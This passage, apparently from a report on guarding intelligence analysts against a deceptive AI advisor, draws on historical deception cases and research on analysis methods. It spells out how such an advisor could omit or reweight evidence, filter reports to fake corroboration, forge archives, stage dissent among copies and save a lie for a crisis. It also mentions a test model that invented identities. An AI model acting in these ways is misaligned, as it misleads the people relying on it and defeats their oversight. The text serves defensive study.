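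Adding the deception hypothesis can also lead analysts to dismiss a real attack. If the rival is preparing to strike, analysts who chose the 2% prior for deception will still put the chance of a strike at 4%. Further warnings through the same advisor make matters worse, because each is more probable under deception than under a strike. After ten alarming reports, the probability of a strike would be 99.8% without the deception hypothesis and 0.3% with it. Even with a 0.01% prior for deception, the probability of a strike would peak at about 74% after six reports and fall to 38% after ten. Commanders who dismissed genuine war plans as planted may have reasoned similarly.

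These figures assume a clumsy deceiver that always produces alarming reports. A careful one could produce each alarming report with a probability of 0.6, matching the pattern of a real threat. The reports would then not help analysts distinguish a strike from a deception. With the 2% prior, the analysts would put the probability of a strike at 29% instead of 4%.

Reports the advisor cannot influence have a different effect. Suppose another alarming report is of this kind, again with a probability of 0.6 if the rival is preparing to strike and 0.2 if it isn't. With the 2% prior, one such report raises the probability of a strike from 4% to 10%, and three raise it to 51%.

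The arithmetic helps less against an advisor that hides a threat. If the analysts look for the same five signs and find none, the probability of a strike falls from 1% to about 0.03%. Allowing a 2% chance that the advisor would suppress every sign raises it to only 0.09%, and few leaders would act on either figure. The signs are normally absent during an exercise, so finding none gives the analysts almost no reason to suspect the advisor.

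### What experiments have found

Researchers have tested whether analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) makes people more accurate, more consistent or less biased, but none of the experiments described here measured whether it helps people detect a deceiver.

Some early results were encouraging. The Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006) describes a 2000 study in which Robert Folker found that analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) had a significant advantage over less formal approaches. In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (2004), Cheikes, Brown and colleagues tested 24 people and found that ACH reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, but only among those with no professional experience of analysis.

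*The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reports the most relevant experiment. The researchers randomly assigned 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation to either half a day of ACH training or no training. The analysts then judged which of four fictional tribes a captive belonged to, knowing each tribe's share of the population and how common each of 12 characteristics was in each tribe. The correct answer was a tribe with a 46% probability by Bayes' theorem.

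In the ACH group, 36% chose the correct tribe, compared with 33% of the untrained group. With about 25 people in each group, this comparison can't rule out a substantial benefit or harm. The groups differed more clearly in method. Only 12% of the ACH group used the base rates, compared with 52% of the untrained group. Only one of the 25 ACH users applied the scoring rule consistently to all the evidence, and nine reached a final conclusion that didn't match their own matrix. But 60% of the ACH group checked how far their conclusion depended on particular assumptions, which only one untrained analyst did. The ACH group was also more likely to consider which evidence was diagnostic.

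The experiment excluded deception by telling analysts to assume that the captive had taken a truth serum and that his answers were accurate. It also gave them all four hypotheses, so it could not show whether ACH leads people to consider an explanation they would otherwise have missed. Dhami and colleagues argue that a method that doesn't help with such a tidy problem is unlikely to help with a messy one. That argument is reasonable for ACH's scoring step, but less so for its listing of hypotheses, which matters most when the problem is messy.

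*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) analysed the probabilities that the same analysts gave. Using analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) didn't improve their accuracy. Statistically adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100%, then averaging across analysts, cut the error by 61%. Averaging cancels mistakes that differ from person to person, so it would do little to correct a bias that all the analysts had picked up from the same advisor.

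Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, came closer to ordinary intelligence work by using sources of uneven quality. They asked 227 Canadian graduates, recruited online, to decide in six cases whether a graffiti suspect was a gang member or a street artist. Each case had a background check and two informants, and participants saw the informants' ratings for reliability and credibility on NATO's scale. ACH did not improve coherence on any measure. Between two cases with the same structure, participants' probabilities differed by an average of 22 percentage points with ACH and 18 without it, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

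In the same study, when ACH users considered an informant's claim no better than a coin toss, it still had about a third of the effect of a perfectly reliable claim on their ratings. It should have had no effect. A deceptive advisor could therefore influence a matrix by filling it with worthless items that all support the same hypothesis.

Karvetski and Mandel also cite an experiment by Martha Whitesmith that used an intelligence scenario. She found that ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order in which information arrives. Participants' judgments of the information's credibility depended most on whether they thought someone might be deceptive or dishonest, but the experiment did not measure whether they could identify deception. More recent work has tested parts of ACH, such as the layout of the matrix.

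The best evidence on how people reason about a source that may be lying comes from a study that didn't use ACH. In *Deception in evidential reasoning*, Pilditch, Fries and Lagnado (2019) gave 180 people in Britain a police case in which a suspect had a 10% chance of being a mob's hitman. Two inspectors were right 95% of the time when honest, but had a 10% chance of being in league with the mob, in which case they knew the truth and always lied.

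If both inspectors said the suspect was the hitman, the probability that they were corrupt should have risen to about 52%, because honest inspectors would seldom both accuse a man so unlikely to be guilty. If both cleared him, it should have fallen to about 1%. On average, participants raised their estimate too little after an accusation and also raised it when the inspectors cleared him. When the inspectors contradicted each other, they could not both have been lying, yet participants still put the chance of corruption at 25%. Their reasoning improved once independent witnesses reported.

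According to the correct answers in this study, a report that says what everyone expects should make people less suspicious of its source. A deceptive advisor that describes the border build-up as the usual exercise would therefore draw less suspicion even from users who reasoned perfectly.

### When the advisor fills in the matrix

The CIA put Heuer's book on its website, so current AI models have very probably seen ACH in training. A deceiver familiar with the method knows that a few diagnostic items decide the result. Stech and Elsässer point out that their ranking of evidence is as useful to a deception planner as to an analyst, because it shows what to hide, what needs a cover story and what to fake. They were also building deception-planning software at the time. An advisor that fills in the matrix decides the ratings itself, so it doesn't have to guess how the target will rate each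 item, as a human planner does.

The damage a deceptive advisor could do depends on which steps analysts delegate to it. If it proposes the hypotheses, it can omit one, and people are bad at noticing what is missing from a list. It can also add so many variants that analysts lose track. Heuer thinks more than seven hypotheses may be unmanageable. Analysts can largely prevent this by writing their own list first and letting the advisor suggest additions but not deletions. They would also have to include the hypothesis that the advisor is slanting its reports. In Heuer's sixth step, they imagine the plans of a foreign deceiver but don't consider whether their own software is deceiving them.

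Selecting the evidence gives the advisor more power. Suppose it leaves the officer's remark out of the border matrix. The annual exercise then has no minuses, while the invasion with no cover story still has one. The disguised invasion also has none, but exercises are far more common, so the analysts will probably settle on the exercise. Every remaining mark is correct. Rechecking the original documents, as the sixth step recommends, would expose the training schedule if it were forged, but it would not reveal the missing remark, because analysts check only the items in the matrix.

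An advisor that rates the evidence can skew the analysis without leaving anything out. Karvetski and Mandel used a scoring scheme modelled on a common ACH program. A hypothesis loses four points for a very inconsistent item if the analyst rates the item high for both credibility and relevance, but only one point if both ratings are low. By describing the officer as a doubtful source on a side issue, the advisor could cut the weight of the remark by three-quarters. The documentation for ACH doesn't define "consistent", so it would be hard to prove such a rating wrong. In another experiment that Karvetski and Mandel cite, ACH users counted two perfectly correlated clues as if they were independent, so an advisor could also skew the result by entering one intercept as two reports.

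Making the advisor use a matrix still has some value. In a two-page summary, it can play down the officer's remark by putting it in a subordinate clause, but a matrix requires it to enter a rating, which an analyst can compare with the original recording. Heuer recommends ACH partly for this audit trail. The experiments give little reason to expect the method to produce more accurate conclusions, but they don't count against using it to record what the advisor did with each item. The record is useful only if someone checks it against material that the advisor hasn't processed.

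### A matrix built from raw material

Alternatively, people could build the matrix themselves from the original recordings, photographs and agents' reports, using their own translators. The advisor could not then choose or rate the rows, so it could no longer hide the officer's remark by ranking it fortieth. It could still have influenced what the service collected, and months of its briefings might have shaped what the analysts expect.

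An office that relies on an advisor because nobody can read four hundred reports can't read them all to check the advisor, but it could read a random sample. If the advisor has omitted 10 of the 400 reports and the analysts draw 40 at random, they have about a 65% chance of drawing at least one of the ten. If the advisor has omitted only the officer's remark, their chance of finding it is 10%. Sampling is much better at catching a broad slant than a single well-chosen omission, and a deceiver that understands ACH would know that one omission may be enough. It helps to choose the sample after the advisor has submitted its matrix, and by a method the advisor can't predict.

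Analysts can also direct some of their own reading. Before they see the advisor's version, they can write down what they would expect to observe under each hypothesis, then search the raw material for it. If the army were preparing to invade, officers would probably mention how long the troops were staying. An analyst who has written this down has a reason to go through the radio recordings, even if the advisor's summary leaves them out.

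Once the two matrices are complete, the analysts can compare them cell by cell. Many of the differences will have honest causes. In the British experiment, hardly any of the analysts using ACH applied their own scoring rule consistently, so two matrices filled in honestly would often differ. A service that treated every difference as a sign of deception would raise many false alarms. To learn how much disagreement is normal, the service could have two teams of people rate the same sample separately. Differences between the teams and the advisor would deserve more attention if they were larger than normal and mostly favoured the same conclusion. Even then, the cause might be an error by the advisor rather than deception, but the service would know which original reports to read next.

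## Confirming a report through independent channels

Comparing two matrices is useful only because people built one of them without the advisor. Intelligence services likewise check single reports against independent sources. If an agent says that the army on the border will invade, the analyst looks for a photograph or an intercept that supports the claim. A match independently confirms the report only if the sources' errors don't share a cause, and an AI advisor that processes every source can introduce the same error into all of them.

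### Both halves of Jones's Lemma

Jones's Lemma is named after R. V. Jones, the physicist who ran British scientific intelligence in the Second World War. Its familiar half is that more channels make deception harder. But according to the US Army's battlefield deception manual (*FM 90-2 Chapter 1*), the lemma also holds that, within limits, the more channels the deceiver controls, the more likely the target is to believe the deception.

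Heuer notes that people are more confident in a conclusion based on a small amount of consistent evidence than in one based on more evidence with some contradictions. A deceiver who takes over another channel therefore adds a supporting report and removes a possible contradiction.

In an essay on the relevance of practical jokes to physics, which *Science Spoofs, Physics Pranks and Astronomical Antics* (2021) dates to 1957, Jones observed that telephone hoaxes are easy because the hoaxer has only a voice to fake. Similarly, strips of metal foil dropped from aircraft looked like bombers on radar but fooled no other means of detection. A naval mine that responded only to a ship's magnetic field, sound and pressure wave together was much harder to trigger with a decoy, because a decoy that produces all three is almost a ship. Jones concluded that two or three physically different means of detection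 may be worth more than a single one that has received all the effort.

Independent channels have to differ in how they physically detect things. In February 1942, three German warships escaped from the French port of Brest while German stations jammed British radar. The Germans had jammed it at the same time every day, and the operators had come to blame the interference on the atmosphere. More radar stations of the same kind would have been vulnerable to the same trick, but jamming can't stop a pilot from seeing ships on the sea below.

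Faking a physical channel can also take a lot of resources. In 1941 Germany pretended to prepare an invasion of England to hide the movement of its armies toward the Soviet Union. Eight infantry divisions were supposed to cross the English Channel, but the planners could find only five landing barges and ten fishing boats for the exercises. According to the US Army manual, this shortage made the story unbelievable.

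A deceptive AI advisor could make physically different channels appear to agree without using physical decoys, by changing captions, translations and summaries. It would also see any contradiction between the channels before the analyst did. A camera, a radio receiver and a person fail in different ways, but this protects the analyst only until one system processes the output of all three.

### What a second source is worth

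Suppose a source reports an attack with probability 0.8 when one is coming and 0.2 when none is. Its report has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or 4. If a second source of the same quality reports the attack independently, the two reports together have a ratio of 4 × 4, or 16.

Now suppose that half the time the second source repeats the first source's report, and the other half it judges for itself. If an attack is coming, the first source reports it with probability 0.8. The second then agrees with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.9, so the chance that both report an attack is 0.72. If no attack is coming, the first source reports one with probability 0.2 and the second agrees with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.6, so the chance that both report an attack is 0.12. Two reports of an attack are therefore 0.72 ÷ 0.12, or 6, times as likely when one is coming as when none is. If the second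 source always repeats the first, its report adds no information and the ratio stays at 4, the same as for the first source alone.

| How often the second source repeats the first | Likelihood ratio of both reports | Probability of an attack, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 16 | 64% |
| 10% of the time | 11.7 | 57% |
| 25% of the time | 8.5 | 49% |
| 50% of the time | 6 | 40% |
| Always | 4 | 31% |

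If a second source copies the first only a quarter of the time, the pair's combined likelihood ratio falls by almost half. Adding more sources that sometimes copy helps less than one might expect. Five independent sources that all report an attack have a combined ratio of 1,024. If four of the five each copy the first source half the time, the ratio is about 20, barely more than two independent sources would give.

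Analysts usually don't know how often one source repeats another, but they can get some idea from how often the two have disagreed. Two independent sources that are each right 80% of the time should contradict each other on 32% of questions. If one repeats the other half the time, they should disagree on 16%, and if it always does, they should never disagree. Independent sources this accurate would agree on twenty questions in a row less than once in 2,000 tries. The test works for sources that copy out of laziness or habit, but a deceiver who knew about it could have its sources disagree about things that don't matter.

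### How Britain ran Germany's spies

British intelligence took care that its controlled sources didn't sound too much alike. *The Double-Cross System in the War of 1939 to 1945* (Masterman, 1972) describes how MI5, the British security service, turned captured German spies into double agents. Masterman took part in the work and wrote the account in 1945 as an internal report. He claims that for most of the war MI5 "actively ran and controlled the German espionage system in this country".

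Masterman lists six main sources of German information about Britain: aerial reconnaissance, intercepted radio messages, prisoners of war, pre-1940 knowledge that the Germans could update from newspapers, neutral embassies, and agents. MI5 controlled nearly all of the agents but did not claim to control the other five sources. Those sources limited what the agents could say, because an aerial photograph might contradict a false report. To support a story about an invasion fleet, the British set out dummy landing craft for the agents to report.

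The method was slow because an agent spent months or years sending mostly true information before anyone used him for an important lie. Every message needed written approval under a system overseen by the Twenty Committee, which met weekly from January 1941 to May 1945. The committee also compared the agents' reports to make sure they didn't contradict each other on important facts or match too closely. When the Germans asked an agent about factories in Wolverhampton, he went to look at them if he could, or MI5 sent someone in his place. The files on one agent, code-named Garbo, filled more than fifty volumes, and Masterman thought no officer should handle more than two major cases at once. An AI advisor could keep such records for thousands of stories and make them agree without a committee.

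As a precaution, German officers often gave a new spy the name of an existing agent to contact in an emergency, but MI5 almost always controlled that agent already. The double agents could also steer the questions they received. An agent who faced awkward questions about troops in East Anglia might mention rumours of movements in Scotland and offer to go there. An AI advisor that suggests follow-up questions could steer an analyst's inquiries in the same way.

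MI5 once tried to expose one of its own agents to the Germans through deliberate blunders, but they kept trusting him, which shows how much contradiction a trusted source can survive. Masterman's explanation is more institutional than psychological. The German officer who ran an agent owed his prestige, and presumably some of his income, to that agent's reputation, so he defended him against doubters. His superiors in Berlin rarely knew a case well enough to spot inconsistencies. When the agents reported preparations to invade Norway and no invasion came, the Germans had easier explanations than treachery. The British might have dropped the plan, or they might have fooled an honest agent with dummy boats. An office that has staked its reputation on an AI advisor could find similar excuses for it.

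British codebreakers also read German messages, and the resulting intelligence, known as Ultra, showed whether the reports reached Berlin and whether anyone believed them. The deceiver was using a channel that the target didn't know about. But the British could misread this evidence. Before the Normandy landings, Ultra showed that German troops were staying in Norway, and the Allies took this as proof that their threats against Norway had worked. The US Army manual says instead that Hitler kept the troops there because he regarded Norway as his "zone of destiny", whatever the double agents reported. Masterman thought such threats did influence German deployments. The troops would have stayed under either explanation, so the evidence had a likelihood ratio close to 1.

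MI5's mistake about Germany's other spies is more encouraging for defenders against deception. For years the British assumed that Germany had undiscovered agents in Britain whose reports could expose the double agents, so they sent fewer lies than they could have. The assumption was wrong, and Masterman regretted the missed opportunities. But the mere possibility of other channels had restrained a skilled deceiver, even though those channels didn't exist. An intelligence service could try for the same effect by checking some of an advisor's work against sources the advisor doesn't know about and can't identify. We can only guess whether an AI system would respond to this uncertainty as MI5 did.

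Masterman warns against expecting such favourable conditions again. After June 1940 Britain was nearly cut off from the Continent, and lawful travellers could arrive only through Sweden or Portugal, so MI5 had few entrances to watch. An analyst on a classified network with no outside connection may be in a similar position to the German officers in Berlin, because information arrives by a few routes and all of it may pass through one advisor.

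### One forgery, several reports

Sources can lose their independence even when no single deceiver controls them. In circular reporting, one report travels by several routes and appears to be several reports. A well-documented example is the American intelligence on Iraq and uranium from Niger, which the US Senate Select Committee on Intelligence examined in its 2004 report on prewar intelligence.

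By November 2002, someone could have counted three sources for the claim that Iraq had sought uranium from Niger. In late 2001 and early 2002, a foreign intelligence service told the CIA that Niger had agreed to sell uranium to Iraq, and one of its reports included what it described as the verbatim text of the agreement. In October 2002, an Italian journalist gave the American embassy in Rome documents about the same deal. In November, a French official told the State Department that France had information about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium in Niger, and believed it.

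In March 2003 the International Atomic Energy Agency announced that the documents were not authentic. The Senate committee found that the American government learned that same month that France had based its initial assessment on them. The foreign service's reports seem to have had the same origin, since the presidential commission on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction reported in 2005 that the "verbatim" text contained the same errors as the forgeries. Three independent reports with a likelihood ratio of 4 each would have a combined ratio of 64, but three versions of one document have a ratio of 4 at most, and less if the document is a forgery.

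Lord Butler's 2004 review of British intelligence found that Britain had reporting from several sources that Iraqi officials had visited Niger in 1999 to seek uranium, and that it didn't have the forged documents when it made its judgment. Exposing the forgery therefore didn't refute those reports, though they may still have been wrong. It is useful to ask where any report came from, because even allies who reach the same conclusion may have relied on different sources.

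In the Niger case, it was hard to ask whether the reports shared a source, because intelligence services hide their sources from each other, usually for good reasons. An analyst could have judged every intermediary honest and still have counted one forgery three times. The case of Curveball, the Iraqi informant behind false reports of mobile biological weapons laboratories, was different because the problem was his own honesty.

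AI systems could make such loops faster and more common. For example, an advisor summarises an agent's report as evidence of an invasion, and an analyst files the summary in a shared database. Another office's system retrieves it and describes it as "recent reporting". An ally receives that description, includes it in its own assessment and sends the assessment back. This can happen without deception, but a deceptive advisor would only have to slant the first summary to exploit it. The defence is to permanently label each piece of raw information when a service collects it, and to require every later summary to include the labels of everything it used. Analysts can then count origins instead of documents, provided the advisor doesn't write the labels.

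### Forging, filtering and summarising

Which channels remain clean depends on what the advisor can do. An advisor that forges its inputs might alter a transcript in the archive or replace a photograph. Analysts who go back to that archive will find the forged material, which will seem to confirm the report. The clean channels are those the advisor can't write to, such as a copy that the listening station keeps for itself or an ally's recording of the same broadcast. Forging is the most powerful of these methods but also the most exposed to detection, because a single mismatch between two copies would show that one had been changed. The mismatch would not show whether the advisor or an outside intruder had changed it.

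An advisor that filters reports leaves the originals intact but chooses which ones people see. Confirmation can then fail badly even when the sources are independent. Suppose again that each source reports an attack with probability 0.8 when one is coming and 0.2 when none is, and that twenty sources report on the border in a week when no attack is coming. On average four will raise a false alarm, and the chance of at least four is 59%. If exactly four do, the advisor can forward those reports and withhold the sixteen that saw nothing unusual. The analyst then sees four independent sources in agreement, with an apparent likelihood ratio of 4 × 4 × 4 × 4, or 256, which raises a 10% chance of an attack to 97%. With all twenty reports, the analyst would have put the chance close to zero.

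The analyst needs to know how many sources reported, and the independent channel for this is the collectors' own record of what they sent. A count from the people who run the agents and listening stations would show twenty reports where the advisor had presented four. Calling the four agents back would not help, since they would repeat what they had said, and neither would checking that they had never met. An advisor can also select reports to reassure its users when an attack is coming, since about four of the twenty sources will probably miss it and the advisor can present only those.

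An advisor that only summarises has the least power, because people choose the reports and anyone can open the originals. It can still describe a firm warning as a "possible concern", or give a cook's remark the same weight as a general's. Since the advisor hasn't tampered with any of the channels, an analyst can catch the slant by reading the originals, without any new source, but whether anyone reads them depends on time and habit.

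These differences matter when a service decides what access to give an advisor. Letting it read and summarise an archive is much safer than letting it edit the archive or decide what enters it. Many systems would probably combine these roles, because a single system that searches, translates and summarises is more convenient. Translation is a difficult case because a false translation leaves the recording intact but misleads an analyst who doesn't speak the language, much as a forged recording would.

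### When several AI systems agree

An easy alternative, given the wider choice of models on GenAI.mil, is to ask another AI system for a second opinion. The value of that opinion depends on whether the models make different mistakes.

Different language models often make the same errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models, using two public leaderboards and a job application screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question had four options and each model picked a wrong one at random, they would match a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. But larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their companies and architectures differed.

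Goel and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They built a measure of similarity that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone, since two models that are nearly always right will nearly always agree. By this measure, models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. They also found that a model acting as a judge gave higher scores to models similar to itself. An AI system that checks another's threat assessment might therefore approve it partly because it would have made the same mistake, and a red team of AI systems could have the same weakness.

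The 60% figure comes from exam-style questions with several possible answers, so it doesn't translate directly to threat assessments. When the question is whether an attack is coming, two wrong answers always match, so what matters is how often both models are wrong at once. The models tested are also well behind those of late 2026. The finding that shared errors increased with capability gives little reason to expect newer models to be more independent, but only new measurements could show whether they are.

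Two models that learned the same false claim from the same web pages will both repeat it, even if they never communicate and the claim serves no goal of theirs. A high error correlation is therefore no evidence that models are colluding, but it does mean that their agreement deserves less weight. A low correlation on ordinary test questions would not rule out collusion on a question where the models had something to gain. Copies of a single deceptive advisor would tend to slant their reports the same way without needing to cooperate, because they would have the same goal.

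But people find agreement between AI systems persuasive. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, recruited 348 people online to make predictions about income, criminal reoffending or speed dating. Each participant answered 50 questions, such as whether someone with a given job and education earned more than $50,000 a year. For each question, they answered, saw advice from one, three or five AI advisors, and answered again. The advisors were simple statistical models that were right exactly 70% of the time, with explanations written by GPT-4o.

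Participants with three advisors were more accurate than those with one on the income and dating tasks, by three or four percentage points. Those with five advisors were not significantly more accurate than those with one on any task. If the advisors' errors had been independent, following the majority would have given the right answer 78% of the time with three advisors and 84% with five. On the income task, accuracy with three advisors was 74%. The gap could exist because people don't always follow the majority, or because models built from the same data probably share some errors.

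More worryingly, participants who started with the correct answer on the income task kept it only 21% of the time when all three advisors gave the wrong answer, compared with 60% when one advisor agreed with them. The other two tasks showed the same pattern, although participants were more willing to trust their own answers.

Dissent also kept some participants from correcting their mistakes. On the reoffending task with five advisors, participants who started with a wrong answer switched to a correct one 68% of the time if the advisors were unanimous, but only 35% of the time if one disagreed. A dissenting advisor made people rely less on the majority but no better at telling when it was right. A three-to-two split did not improve accuracy on any task.

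None of these advisors was trying to deceive anyone, and the participants were not analysts. Tsuchiya and Baba point out that AI advisors are easy to copy, so someone could create an artificial majority far more easily than with human advisors. Masterman reports that by the end of the war his colleagues had come to prefer imaginary agents to real ones for deception. The model in UK AISI's July test used a similar technique when it invented several identities to press its case. A deceiver that controlled the whole panel could also stage a dissent and have the dissenter deliberately lose the argument.

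### What would count as independent

Raw sensor data that people read themselves comes closest to an independent channel. In the border case, photographs would go from the satellite's ground station to a trained interpreter, and recordings to someone who speaks the language, before the advisor labels or ranks anything. The army might still mislead the interpreter with dummy tanks, but a foreign army and a deceptive advisor would normally have no common plan, so their deceptions would probably conflict somewhere. The weak point is the choice of what to photograph, because an advisor that recommends where to aim the satellite can keep the field hospital out of the picture without altering any images. People would have to choose some of the targets themselves and keep those choices from the advisor.

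Allied services can help confirm a report if they use different AI systems and have different sources. A service can easily assume that both conditions hold, but checking them is hard. A small number of companies supply the most capable models, so two governments may rely on the same one under different names, and the research on correlated errors suggests that buying from different companies only partly solves this problem. The Niger case shows that an ally may also be working from the same document. A service should therefore ask an ally how it knows something before asking what it thinks, and should ask before sharing its own assessment. An ally that can't name its source could still say whether the information came from a person, a document or a sensor, and whether the ally has already passed it to anyone else. In some past cases, those answers would have revealed a shared origin.

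The third government can also talk to the army's government. An AI advisor has little control over what a foreign minister says in a private meeting, as long as the visitors bring a human interpreter and report back in person. A denial may be weak evidence, because a government will deny planning an invasion whether or not it is planning one, which makes the likelihood ratio close to 1. An invitation to inspect the camps is better evidence, because a government with an invasion to hide has more reason to keep inspectors out. Officers who walked through the camps could count the ammunition trucks and see whether the field hospital had stocked blood. They would have to brief the leader themselves so that the advisor couldn't control the summary of their visit.

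## Validating the source

An analyst who has no independent way to check a report has to judge it by its source. Suppose an agent in an army's general staff reports that the army will invade. His case officer would want to confirm that he is the colonel he claims to be, and that a colonel in his post would see invasion plans. The case officer would also ask why he is talking, since a man who wants money or asylum has a reason to invent secrets. He would check the agent's past reports, especially any that came true and that the agent could not have taken from a newspaper. Counterintelligence staff would look for signs that the other side controls the agent. For example, he might supply plenty of accurate detail that always arrives too late to use, or travel abroad to meet his handlers more easily than his colleagues can travel.

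Intelligence services that use NATO's scale grade the source and the report separately, because an honest agent can repeat a false rumour and a habitual liar can report something true. A letter from A to E gives the source's reliability and a number from 1 to 5 gives the report's credibility, with F and 6 for cases that nobody can judge. An untested informant with a plausible story might get F3.

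A patient deceiver can earn good grades for both reliability and credibility. The reliability letter depends heavily on past accuracy, which a deceiver can build up by reporting truthfully on minor matters. The best credibility number, 1, is for information that other sources confirm, and an AI advisor that handles those sources could supply the confirmation itself. The scale also has no separate grade for an advisor that processes someone else's report. If a human agent is graded B, his report keeps that B after the advisor translates and shortens it, even though the analyst is now reading the advisor's words. A service could grade the advisor separately for each kind of work, because accurate translation is little evidence that it selects material fairly.

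### Three failures of validation

Sometimes nobody validates a source. Curveball, an Iraqi engineer who had sought asylum in Germany, was behind the false reports of mobile weapons laboratories. German intelligence passed on his statements but would not let the Americans question him. According to the presidential commission that reported in 2005, the Pentagon's human intelligence service circulated almost 100 of his reports without trying to find out whether he was telling the truth. It saw itself as a conduit and left validation to others. Nearly all the information about the mobile laboratories in the American intelligence estimate of October 2002 came from him. CIA officers first questioned him in March 2004, a year after the invasion of Iraq, and the agency withdrew his reports two months later. The commission also found that officials had identified another source on the subject as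 a fabricator in May 2002 but had not recalled his reports, and analysts kept using them.

An AI advisor could go unvalidated in the same way. The office that buys it may assume the developer has checked it, while the developer assumes the office will.

The CIA's handling of its Soviet agents failed in a different way, because some officers had doubts and did not pass them on. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow from 1985 to 1994, betrayed the agency's most valuable Soviet agents and its methods of running them. This allowed Moscow to send selected material through agents it controlled. In *Statement to the Public on the Ames Damage Assessment*, Deutch (1995), then the CIA's director, disclosed the findings of a damage assessment and a special report by the agency's inspector general. The finding he called most troubling was that the agency had issued some of its most sensitive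 reports without telling readers that it knew or suspected the agents behind them were under Moscow's control.

The Washington Free Beacon's *CIA Fooled by Massive Cold War Double-Agent Failure* counts 35 reports from double agents and 60 from suspected double agents over eight years, and says the false information reached three presidents. The Los Angeles Times' *CIA Bureau Seen as Conduit for KGB Information* (1995) quotes intelligence sources who blamed the secrecy of the Soviet Division, which lacked the checks most other divisions had. A week later, the Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that a handful of officers who prepared reports bore most of the blame, and that officials had attributed 16 instances to one man. The inspector general also held three former directors responsible. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Of Knowing and Not Knowing*, they replied that they could not have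 known Moscow controlled the agents until they understood what had gone wrong in 1985 and 1986.

The harm is hard to measure. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that, according to Deutch, the damage assessment had found no major case in which the Soviets manoeuvred arms control negotiators into a concession. This doesn't rule out smaller effects or effects on decisions other than arms control. The failure to warn readers is better established than its consequences, and it could easily recur with an AI advisor. A technical office might record that the system misbehaved in a test while a minister kept reading its summaries without any warning.

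Ana Montes passed repeated security checks while spying for Cuba. Cuban intelligence recruited her in 1984, and she wrote assessments for the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) from 1985 until her arrest in September 2001. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005), much of it redacted, describes these checks. When an official at her previous job suggested that her opposition to US policy on Nicaragua made her disloyal, she told an investigator that a citizen had the right to disagree. In 1991 she admitted having misstated a fact on her job application. The security reviewer noted that she was ready to "twist the truth" but renewed her access. She then requested her own security file under the Privacy Act, photographed it and gave it to the Cubans.

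She also passed a polygraph. In April 1996 a colleague reported his suspicions of her, and an investigator who interviewed her and others could not substantiate them. She won awards, briefed senior officials and became known as a leading expert on Cuba. She memorised secrets instead of taking documents out, and searched classified systems only for subjects she could explain as part of her job. A counterintelligence official told the inspector general's staff that "the only reason we caught her is because we got lucky".

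Neither official inquiry tried to determine whether Montes slanted her assessments. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General examined security and counterespionage procedures, while the government's damage assessment concentrated on the secrets she had put at risk. The Washington Times (2003) described her as able to influence US policy, but that ability isn't evidence that she slanted her work. Montes told investigators that she tried hard not to write anything she could not support with available intelligence. That habit would have kept her from inventing facts, but it would also have made any selective use of true ones very hard to detect. Her case is therefore only weak evidence about slanted analysis, though it is strong evidence that a hostile analyst can survive 16 years of vetting.

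### Applying the checks to an AI advisor

An intelligence service can establish a model's identity more exactly than a person's. A model is essentially a very large file of numbers, and changing any one of them will almost certainly change the file's hash, a short code computed from it. If the hash matches the developer's, the service has the model that the developer tested. But the check doesn't cover the instructions, search tools and stored notes that surround the model, which also affect what it does. A service that reaches the model through the developer's servers can't run the check.

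Access is also easy to establish, because the system can log every document the advisor opens. If the advisor reports something that none of those documents supports, it has made a mistake or invented it. But although good access makes a human agent more believable, it makes a deceptive advisor more dangerous, because the advisor could filter what it passes on from every channel it reads. Unusual curiosity is also a weaker warning sign in an advisor than in a person. Montes kept to her own subject because she believed the DIA could trace her searches, but an advisor that serves the whole office has a legitimate reason to search everything.

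Motive is much harder to check. Montes spied out of conviction, so checking her bank account would have revealed little, and when an investigator asked about her loyalty, she strongly affirmed it. A model's answer to the same question would be no better evidence. Any goals it has come mainly from training, and its developer may not know what they are. Pistillo and colleagues propose that governments define specific behaviours that would disqualify a model from access, much as they judge cleared staff against common guidelines. This would let governments judge models by conduct they can observe instead of by motive, but it won't identify a model that has not yet had an occasion to misbehave.

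A deceptive AI advisor may show none of the usual signs of hostile control. Montes met her Cuban handlers every two or three weeks, mostly in restaurants near Washington's metro stations, so an investigator who followed her could have seen the meetings. A model that acquired its goal in training has no handler and doesn't need to contact anyone. Even a foreign state that had tampered with the model might never communicate with it again. Investigators would have to examine the training data and find out who had been able to alter the model, using records held mostly by the developer. They could also re-run the model on altered material or inspect its internals.

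### Saving a deception for a crisis

Users can check an advisor's past accuracy for themselves more easily than anything else about it, but a patient deceiver can pass this check by telling the truth until a lie would gain the most. Axelrod (1979), in *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, studied when a government should use an asset that works only while the other side is unaware of it, such as a double agent or a broken code. Using the asset may expose it, but saving it means giving up what it could achieve today. In his model, the best policy is to hold the asset until the stakes first reach a set threshold, then use it.

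Axelrod illustrates this with a die. His figures fit a game in which, after each roll, the player can either use the asset, which wins twice the roll in dollars and ends the game, or pay the roll in dollars to hold the asset and roll again.

| The player uses the asset on | Average winnings |
|---|---|
| Any roll | $7.00 |
| Two or more | $7.80 |
| Three or more | $8.25 |
| Four or more | $8.00 |
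| Five or more | $6.00 |
| Six only | −$3.00 |

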